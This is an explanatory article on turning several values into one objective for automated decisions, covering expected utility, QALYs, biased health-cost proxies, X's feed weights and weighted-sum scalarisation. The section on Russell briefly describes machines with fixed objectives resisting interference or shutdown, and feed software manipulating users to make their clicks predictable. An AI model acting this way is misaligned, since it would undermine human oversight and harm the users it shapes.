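# Combining several values into one objective for automated decisions: measurement, comparison between persons, and values without a common scale

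## What it means to decide by a single objective

Many automated systems give each available course of action a number and choose the one with the highest number. A route planner scores roads by travel time, and a lender's software scores applicants by their chance of repaying. Engineers call the formula that produces the number an *objective function*. The courses of action are the *options*, what happens after the system acts is the *outcome*, and *maximisation* is the search for the option with the highest number. Some formulas measure something bad, such as cost or error, and the system then looks for the lowest number, which is the same operation with the sign reversed.

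Deciding by a single objective is simple when only one thing matters. When several things matter, or when an option helps some people and hurts others, somebody has to make a series of judgements before any option can be given a number. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers argued about most of those judgements long before engineers automated them.

Suppose a city's ambulance software must choose one of three dispatch policies. Policy A keeps most ambulances near the dense centre, where most emergencies occur. Policy C spreads them out, and policy B is a compromise between the two. The city cares about how many lives are saved and whether people in the outer district can count on an ambulance arriving in time.

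| Policy | Lives saved a year | Outer-district calls reached within eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% |
| B | 88 | 58% |
| C | 80 | 80% |

No policy matches or beats another in both columns, so the table alone does not determine which to choose. Reaching a decision takes four steps. Someone has to *measure* each value, for instance by using eight-minute arrivals as a proxy for fair access, and *weigh* the values by deciding how many lives a percentage point is worth. Because the gains and losses fall on different residents, someone also has to *add across people*. The column of lives already does this by counting every life equally, wherever the person lived. The software can then *maximise* the resulting objective.

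If the city treats each percentage point as worth a quarter of a life, its objective function is lives plus 0.25 times the percentage. Policy A scores 110, B 102.5 and C 100, so the software picks A. If a point is worth a whole life, the scores are 140, 146 and 160, so it picks C. In both cases, the software only compares three numbers.

### The three parts of utilitarianism

The procedure closely resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that many AI researchers implicitly make utilitarian assumptions when they program algorithms, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. Separating the theory into its component claims makes it easier to see how much of it an objective function assumes.

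The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims. *Consequentialism* is the claim that we should judge acts, rules and institutions by the states of affairs they lead to. *Welfarism* adds that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well off people are in it. *Sum-ranking* adds that to compare two states we need only add up everyone's welfare in each. In a lecture in the Tanner Lectures collection (2024), Sen considers how to divide a good when each person gains less from every further helping. To maximise total utility, the last bit each person receives must add the same amount of utility for everyone. Otherwise, moving a little from one person to another would raise the total. If everyone gains from the good in the same way, the shares are equal, but only because equal shares maximise the sum. If one person has a greater capacity to benefit,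 that person gets more.

One can hold some of these claims without the others. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defends all of them but describes welfarism as utilitarianism without sum-ranking. Someone who accepts welfarism alone can care only about welfare and still give priority to the worst off.

An automated rule is usually consequentialist, because it scores forecast results, though its formula can also penalise a type of action whatever that action leads to. Welfarism is optional. The share of calls reached in eight minutes measures a standard of service, not anyone's welfare, and a company that maximises profit may leave welfare out altogether. Sum-ranking is optional too, since the ambulance software could maximise the survival rate in whichever district has the lowest one, and that would still be a single number. The complaint that totals ignore who gets what is therefore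 a good objection to the lives column, but not to objective functions in general. Every objective function does, however, have to combine all the considerations it covers into one number that ranks the options.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known mathematical argument for having such a number in 1944. It concerns a single chooser who faces risk. A *lottery*, in their sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Dispatch policies are lotteries too, because the figure of a hundred lives under policy A is a forecast averaged over mild and bad winters.

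*Utility* here is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. An *ordinal* utility gives only the ranking of outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example why a ranking is not enough to compare gambles. One gamble offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now higher than the first's. Averaging therefore requires a *cardinal* scale, which also fixes the relative size of the gaps between outcomes.

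Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a cardinal scale exists for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, there is some mixture of X and Z, with the right probabilities, that is exactly as good as Y.
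- *Independence*: if X is at least as good as Y, it stays so when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery Z.

Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose an official prefers policy A to policy C, then learns of a one-in-ten chance of a strike that would stop all ambulances under either policy. The strike has the same probability and the same effect under both policies, so it should not reverse her preference.

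The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function *u* assigns each outcome a number such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' *u* values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the core of the proof. A traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. We set *u* at 1 for Cardiff and 0 for Amsterdam. Continuity implies that she finds some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then *u* for Bangkok is 0.75. Independence implies that we can replace Bangkok with this equivalent lottery wherever it appears as a prize, and the traveller will be indifferent to the change. An even chance of Bangkok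 or Amsterdam thus becomes a three-eighths chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers lotteries where it is higher.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Had we started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4. The scale is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both that *u* exists and that it is unique in this sense. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so anyone who disputes the theorem's conclusion has to dispute at least one of the four conditions.

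The standard defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money and gain nothing. A traveller who would swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam ends up where she began, with less money. Continuity may hold even when one of the outcomes is death. Few people think they would risk their lives for $10, but people do cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of being killed. Many philosophers criticise completeness, and even Li calls it an idealisation.

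The French economist Maurice Allais devised a counterexample to independence that involves two choices. In the first, people can have $2,400 for certain, or a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. In the second, they can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. No function *u* fits both answers. The first implies that 0.34 *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 *u*($2,500) + 0.01 *u*($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. People who answer this way often explain that getting nothing is worse when they could have had a sure $2,400. That does not sound foolish, and decision theorists still disagree about whether to revise independence or the description of the outcomes.

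The theorem establishes less than its reputation suggests, even for someone who accepts all four conditions. It concerns consistency, so an official who ranks the ambulance policies A, B, C and a colleague who ranks them C, B, A can both satisfy every condition, and the theorem favours neither ranking. It also does not supply the weights. It assigns a number to the whole outcome "100 lives, 40%" but does not determine how lives and response times contribute to that number, or whether a weighted sum describes their contribution.

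The number *u* also does not measure welfare. A nurse may prefer a dangerous posting out of duty, and *u* will then be higher for that posting even if it leaves her worse off.

The numbers of different people do not share a unit. Two travellers might both rate Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and so make identical choices between lotteries over these cities. Yet for one of them the scale might run from "living hell to a dream come true", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and for the other from bad to quite bad. Sending one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok gives a total of 1.75 whichever traveller goes to Cardiff, but that total has no meaning until somebody has justified comparing the two scales. The theorem supports a single number only for a single chooser, so using one for a city of half a million people needs a further argument.

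### Why engineers want one number

In what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the "standard model" of AI, people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The model extends well beyond AI. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The system then learns the behaviour with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

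One attraction is that a number ranks every pair of options. The software never stalls because two policies seem too different to compare. (Whether it should sometimes stall is another matter.)

A single number also makes it possible to search a large set of options. A city that places 20 ambulances among 50 stations, with at most one at each station, has about 47 trillion possible arrangements, far too many for a committee to discuss. An algorithm can start with one arrangement, move an ambulance, and keep the change if the score goes up. This requires a definite way to tell whether each change is an improvement, which the score provides.

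A single objective also makes decisions easier to audit. An inspector can read the formula, rerun last year's decisions, change a weight and see which decisions would have come out differently. Identical cases get identical scores, and *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) reports that proponents of algorithms in hiring and sentencing give this consistency as one reason to prefer them to human judges, whose decisions vary. An experienced dispatcher may well choose better than the formula, but it is much harder to check how she weighed one value against another. An audit can show that the software applied the formula faithfully, but not that the formula was a good one.

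### Russell's proposal

Russell's criticism of the standard model begins with that limit, and his alternative is the best-known statement of the preference-based approach for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, people are very unlikely to specify their objectives completely and correctly. A more capable machine makes the error worse, because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively and has reason to resist interference. His current example is software that selects social media content, usually to maximize clicks or something similar. He argues that such software can learn to change users so that their clicks become more predictable.

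Russell proposes three principles in place of a fixed objective. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences; the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. By preferences he means "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which applies the vocabulary of von Neumann and Morgenstern to everything a person might care about. Behaviour includes requests, commands and inaction.

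In the ambulance case, the uncertainty matters if the software can ask about the city's preferences before it chooses. Suppose it considers a percentage point equally likely to be worth a quarter of a life or a whole one. If it can never find out which, it may as well use the average weight, 0.625, and choose policy C, which scores 130. This is the same method it would use if it were certain of the weight. Now suppose it can ask first. If the answer is a quarter, it adopts A and scores 110; if the answer is a whole life, it adopts C and scores 160. The average is 135, so asking is worth the equivalent of five lives a year, but a machine with a fixed weight would assign it no value.

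Russell and his colleagues study this in *assistance games*, mathematical models in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to help achieve it while learning what it is. One result is that a robot unsure of the person's preferences never expects to lose by letting her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she would not want. This is a serious advantage over a fixed objective, but it depends on how accurately the robot infers her preferences from her behaviour. Russell admits that a machine that took every human action as rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose.

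Critics often ask whose values Russell wants to install in machines. In a reply that Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that putting values in is the mistake to avoid, and that a machine could in principle learn a separate model of preferences for each person on Earth. He argues that even a simple utilitarian AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect the plurality of what people want. An action that affected only one community would follow that community's preferences, and where communities conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs whether or not a machine is involved. This is a good reply to the charge of imposing a single creed, but a weaker answer to those who doubt that preferences are the right thing to count, including Tasioulas, who reads Russell as a preference utilitarian.

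In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumptions across much of AI practice and distinguish four: people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They reject all four as general principles. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is relevant to the first two at most, and does not support the last.

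Russell leaves the last one open. His 2022 essay lists among the unsolved problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, what to do about the preferences of evil individuals, and how to compare preferences between people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a partial answer. It derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from the four conditions above and a requirement to respect unanimous preferences, but does not by itself determine the weights.

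## Measuring a single value

Harsanyi's sum and the ambulance score both need a number for each thing they combine. Getting even one such number is hard. People have to define the value, choose a proxy they can observe, and collect data on the proxy. Each step can make the number a less accurate measure of the value.

All three gaps appear in the share of outer-district calls reached within eight minutes. The city values fair access to emergency care. Officials might define that as every resident having an equal chance that help arrives in time to matter. They could also define it as equal spending per resident, which would leave a remote farm waiting much longer, and data can't settle which definition is right. Nobody can directly observe whether help came in time to matter, so the city counts arrivals within eight minutes. That is too slow for many cardiac arrests and faster than necessary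 for a broken wrist. The software has only timestamps to work with. If the clock starts when a dispatcher assigns a vehicle, the software counts a call as a success even when the caller waits five minutes in the phone queue and seven more for the ambulance.

Social scientists call a measure *reliable* if repeating it gives the same answer, and *valid* if it captures what its users want it to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies these terms to algorithms and argues that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept and how it is measured. Random mistakes in timestamps largely cancel out over thousands of calls, but if an error is larger for one group of people than for another, more data makes the result more precise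 without correcting it.

### Years of healthy life

Health economists have worked on this problem for half a century. Their standard unit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a score for the person's health during that year. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and states that people consider worse than death score below 0. Ten years at 0.8 equal eight QALYs. The unit lets a health service compare treatments as different as hip replacement and chemotherapy, usually by dividing each treatment's cost by the QALYs it adds and comparing the result with a price per QALY.

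In this calculation, "health" often means a person's answers to the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of the five questions has five possible answers, which gives 3,125 possible health states. None of the questions cover sight, hearing or tiredness, so a treatment that restores someone's hearing may barely change their measured health.

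Two classic methods then give each state a score. In the *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. Someone who answers "eight" gives the state a score of 8/10, or 0.8. In the *standard gamble*, the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that brings full health with probability *p* and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies *p* until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at *p* = 0.9, the score is 0.9. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction again, with full health in place of Cardiff and death in place of Amsterdam.

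One person can easily give both answers, and the standard gamble usually produces the higher score. The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a patient with this condition has ten years to live. One treatment would cure the condition without prolonging life, and another would add two years without curing it.

| Treatment | QALYs gained if the score is 0.8 | QALYs gained if the score is 0.9 |
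|---|---|---|
| Cure for the ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.0 | 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.0 |
| Two more years with the condition | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |

The cure is better according to the time trade-off and worse according to the standard gamble.

The methods disagree because each measures something besides health. Time trade-off answers also depend on how much people value later years. Someone who values them less loses little by giving up the last two of ten, so she will do it even for a modest improvement in health. If a respondent discounts the future at 5% a year, an answer of eight years implies a score of about 0.84.

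Standard gamble answers also depend on how people feel about risk. Many respondents give too much weight to a small chance of death, so they demand very good odds before they will gamble. In the formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices between gambles in 1992, a 90% chance of winning influences a decision as though it were about 71%. For someone who decides this way, indifference at 90% implies a score of about 0.71, and the standard gamble now gives a lower score than the time trade-off. The health economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that the biases in the standard gamble mostly push scores up, while those in the time trade-off partly offset one another. This is a reason to prefer the time trade-off, even though only the standard gamble is supported by a theorem.

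The score also depends on whom the interviewer asks. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public gave life on dialysis a score of 0.39, and dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Patients adapt to an illness in ways that healthy people do not foresee. Healthy people may picture the shock of the diagnosis and forget how much of ordinary life would continue. But patients may also have lowered their standard of good health, in which case their higher score partly reflects a change in the scale.

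NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, uses both groups. Patients describe their own health on the questionnaire, and the public's valuations turn the description into a score. The argument for using the public's valuations is that the public pays for the service and any of its members may need it. The argument against is that most of them have never lived in the states they are scoring. But using patients' valuations instead would have the awkward effect of making a cure for dialysis patients look less valuable and keeping them alive on dialysis look more valuable. Ten years of restored health in place of dialysis is worth 6.1 QALYs at the public's score and only 4.4 at the patients' own.

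### Need for care

A QALY is at least based on questions about health. Many automated systems instead use a number that somebody already collects for another purpose. The best-known failure of this kind involved software that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care, offered through programmes with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year and used the prediction as its measure of need.

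*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, examined software that used predicted costs to score patients for a care programme. The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, which automatically identified anyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because the hospital system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

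Spending on a patient depends on how ill she is and how easily she can get treatment. If two patients are equally ill but one receives only 80% as much care, a cost model will rate that patient as 20% less needy, and a more accurate cost model will do so more consistently. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the programme had admitted patients by illness instead, the Black share of patients it automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

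The researchers then trained new models on the same records with the same methods, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A target combining health and cost, developed with the manufacturer, reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is unusually good evidence that using cost as a proxy caused the disparity.

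Counting chronic conditions makes people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients were sicker at the same score by those measures too. It is also unresolved whether "need" means how ill patients are or how much extra nursing would help them, and the most ill patients are not always the ones it would help most.

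Soon after the study appeared, New York State's regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published a manual for health organisations on how to carry out the same audit, beginning with the difference between what an algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Under the rule, hospitals and insurers must look for tools whose *inputs* measure race, sex, age or similar traits. This focus is an odd fit for the Optum case, which made the problem famous, because the error there was in the target.

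### What users want

Companies that run social media feeds have to estimate what people want, and they do it for every user many times a day. X, formerly Twitter, chooses a small number of posts for each user's "For You" page. It cannot observe whether someone wants to see a post, so it predicts what she will do with it. The company published the code for the feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and added the weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The core of the formula is a weighted sum:

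score of a post = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

Social Media Today listed the main weights in the August release:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 |
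| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose two posts compete for a place in a user's feed. The first is a friend's holiday photo, which she has a 20% chance of liking, a 1% chance of replying to and a 0.2% chance of sharing by link. It scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04, or 0.19. The second is a stranger's insult aimed at people who vote as she does. She has only a 2% chance of liking it, but an 8% chance of replying, a 0.5% chance of sharing it by link and a 0.05% chance of reporting it. It scores 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.117, or about 0.39, and ranks above the photo. If her chance of reporting it were 0.2%, its score would drop to about 0.04. The order of the feed can therefore depend on small differences in the predicted probability that she will report a post, which she almost never does.

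Replies have long carried extra weight. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, or 150 likes, according to CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics. The weights also change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists the penalty for "not interested" as 43.2 in August and 55.72 in December. Outsiders can inspect these numbers but cannot confirm that the live site runs the published code.

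The score may not track what people want. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report. A feed score relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a February 2023 experiment in which Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's feed ranking with the stated preferences of 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

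The algorithm's political tweets were more hostile. Readers judged that 62% of them expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological set, and that 46% expressed animosity towards the other political side, against 38%. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18. These differences are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than the country. But Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so a large gain on the proxy came with almost no gain in what users said they wanted.

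Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of their opinion of each post. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, and a browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers labelled the values each post expressed. Posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's own values. Among the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote, the overall correlation with the user's values was negative.

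Replies seem to explain much of this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were where Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, saw a meaningful mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). A user who replies to object gives the system the same signal as one who replies to agree. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but Epstein does not know whether that is because X carries more right-wing material or because Democrats argue with it more. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. For left-leaning users, the "For You" feed contained 80% more toxic content than the followed accounts did, while for right-leaning users there was no significant difference.

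The study by Epstein and colleagues was observational, so it could not by itself establish that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, strongly supported that explanation but disputed that the finding still applied. Bier wrote in August 2026 that the predictor of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier added that in July the company had multiplied that predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which by Bier's own account cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not formally respond to the study, and the reporter who covered it in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* had noticed no such improvement.

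The change is sensible, since a reply to a friend is better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger, but X still infers what people want from what they do. In October Elon Musk announced models that better predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). People also finish posts that infuriate them, so finishing a post doesn't reliably show that they wanted to see it.

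A defender of revealed preferences might reply that what people say they want is weak evidence of what they value. Someone who claims to want sober reporting but clicks on quarrels may be describing the person she would like to be. This objection has some merit, and stated preferences have visible faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by that user's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. This was mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, while hostility towards that side remained.

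However, different kinds of behaviour, such as clicking and paying, can give conflicting evidence of what people value. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted to read, and enjoyed them more, than recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. Yet with the former, they felt their time was less well spent, were less willing to pay for the service and were less inclined to return. A company that tracked only clicks would conclude that it had served them well.

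*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 young adults, who often engaged with low-quality news that they did not endorse and blamed the ranking for it. We cannot tell from the study how common this conflict is, because the sample was small and the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences.

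### Whether preferences are the right thing to measure

Better click data and better surveys would record preferences more accurately, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even a perfect record would capture people's values. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a preference score discards the reasons. Suppose two users ask to see less of the same post, one because she thinks it is false and the other because he finds it cruel. The system records the same answer from both, even though she may change her mind if the post turns out to be true and he will not. Philosophers call concepts like "cruel" *thick* because they both describe and evaluate a thing, and a preference score omits the description.

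Inferring values from behaviour also poses a mathematical problem. AI researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility for the person and β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If a quarrel is worth one unit more to her than a news report and β is 1, she will open the quarrel about 73% of the time. A system that observes this rate can infer the one-unit difference only if it already knows β. Otherwise, it can infer only the product of β and *U*. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so someone who dislikes quarrels and reliably picks what she dislikes would produce the same data.

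Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity. The assumption that people are not perverse has to come from outside the data. Nobody thinks people are perverse in everything they do, but the assumption is partly wrong in the case of angry replies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems learn the evaluative concepts people use, rather than take preferences as basic, and that an AI assistant follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. This answers the complaint about missing reasons well, but it still requires measurement. To train an assistant to be honest, somebody has to define honesty, choose an observable sign of it, such as the verdicts of trained raters, and collect the verdicts. Feeds that rank posts by weights users place on their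 own values, which Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have built and tested, also require measurement, because something has to score each post for the values it expresses. Epstein suspects that many people care about encountering a range of views, and concedes that this may not be among the 19 values on the questionnaire.

Asking users for reasons has one practical advantage over recording their clicks. When a user marks a post as false, someone else can check whether it is.

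## Setting the exchange rates between values

Even if the ambulance city trusts both of its measures, it still has to decide how many lives one more percentage point of outer-district coverage is worth. The usual way to record such a decision is a weighted sum, like the one that ranks posts on X. It is the simplest form of *scalarisation*, which means turning scores on several values into one number. The city can write its own as:

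score = *w* × lives saved + (1 − *w*) × percentage of calls reached

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1. One more life raises the score by *w*, and one more percentage point raises it by 1 − *w*, so in this formula a point is worth (1 − *w*)/*w* lives. The two rates the city tried earlier, a quarter of a life and one life per point, correspond to *w* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.5. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, since doubling both would double every score.

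Policy A (100 lives, 40% coverage) scores 40 + 60*w*. Policy B (88 lives, 58%) scores 58 + 30*w*, and policy C (80 lives, 80%) scores 80 at any weight. C scores highest if *w* is below 2/3, and A does if it is above. A and C tie at 2/3, where a percentage point of coverage is worth half a life.

The city therefore needs to know only whether a percentage point is worth more or less than half a life, and officials who disagree about the exact weight may still agree about that. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own spending, calls such a threshold a *switching value*. It suggests calculating one for benefits that analysts cannot price, and then explaining whether the true value is likely to reach it.

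### An option that no weight selects

No weight *w* makes policy B score highest, because B beats A only if *w* is below 0.6 and beats C only if *w* is above about 0.73. Yet B is not obviously a bad policy, because neither A nor C *dominates* it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. All three policies belong to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of undominated options.

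B loses at every weight because, on a graph with lives on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical one, it lies below the straight line from C to A. That line falls two percentage points for each extra life, so at 88 lives it stands at 64%, while B reaches only 58%. Points with the same weighted sum also form a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this second line outwards until it touches the last available option. Whatever its slope, it passes B before it reaches the farther of A and C. If B reached 66% of calls, it would lie above the line from C to A and would win at weights between about 0.64 and 0.68.

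*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states two theorems. Any option that scores best on a weighted sum with positive weights is undominated. The converse, that every undominated option scores best under some weights, is guaranteed only when the frontier is convex, which roughly means that it bulges outwards without dents or gaps. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls the undominated options that some weights can select *supported* and the others *unsupported*. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that if the frontier curves inwards along its whole length, only the options at its two ends can win. Engineers have known about this problem for decades, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits papers by Koski in 1985 and by Das and Dennis in 1997.

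This can mislead anyone who searches for a compromise by adjusting weights. As a designer raises *w* from 0.5, the software selects C until *w* reaches 2/3, then switches to A, which saves 20 more lives but reaches half as many outer-district calls in time. No weight she tries will produce B, so she might reasonably conclude that no compromise exists.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the city does not need B. Using policy A on 40% of days and policy C on the rest would save 88 lives on average, the same as B, and reach 64% of calls instead of B's 58%. This is a good reply if the city can alternate, but it fails if the policies require different buildings or if people in the outer district need the same service every day. Some rules that do not add the scores can select B directly.

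### The same weight on a different scale

Setting *w* at 0.6 sounds like a decision that lives matter somewhat more than coverage. On the raw scores it makes a percentage point worth two-thirds of a life, and C wins with 80 against 76 for both A and B. Many analysts would object that the two columns use different units. They would rescale each column so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1:

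rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

| Policy | Lives, rescaled | Coverage, rescaled | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

A now wins, although the forecasts and weights are the same. Each weight applies to the full range of its column, 20 lives in one and 40 percentage points in the other, so a percentage point of coverage is now worth a third of a life. That is below the switching value of half a life. The question of how important lives are compared with coverage has no definite answer until somebody specifies how many lives and how much coverage.

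With rescaling, the result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose we add policy D, which moves nearly every ambulance to the outer district, saves 20 lives and reaches 85% of calls. The lives column now has a range of 80 and the coverage column a range of 45.

| Policy | Lives, rescaled | Coverage, rescaled | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
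| C | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Adding D changes the winner from A to C, even though D itself comes last. Decision theorists call this *rank reversal*. It happens because the 20-life difference between A and C used to span the whole scale and now spans only a quarter of it, so a percentage point is now worth about 1.2 lives. Someone who preferred C from the start could therefore make it win by adding a bad enough alternative.

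The city can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone proposes options. It can also use *swing weighting*, which asks officials to compare specific improvements, such as going from 80 lives to 100 and going from 40% coverage to 80%, and to say which is the larger gain and by how much. If an official thinks the gain in lives is worth one and a half times as much, her weight for the first table is *w* = 0.6. When D is added, she has to raise *w* to about 0.84 to express the same judgement, and A ranks first again.

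### When it makes sense to add

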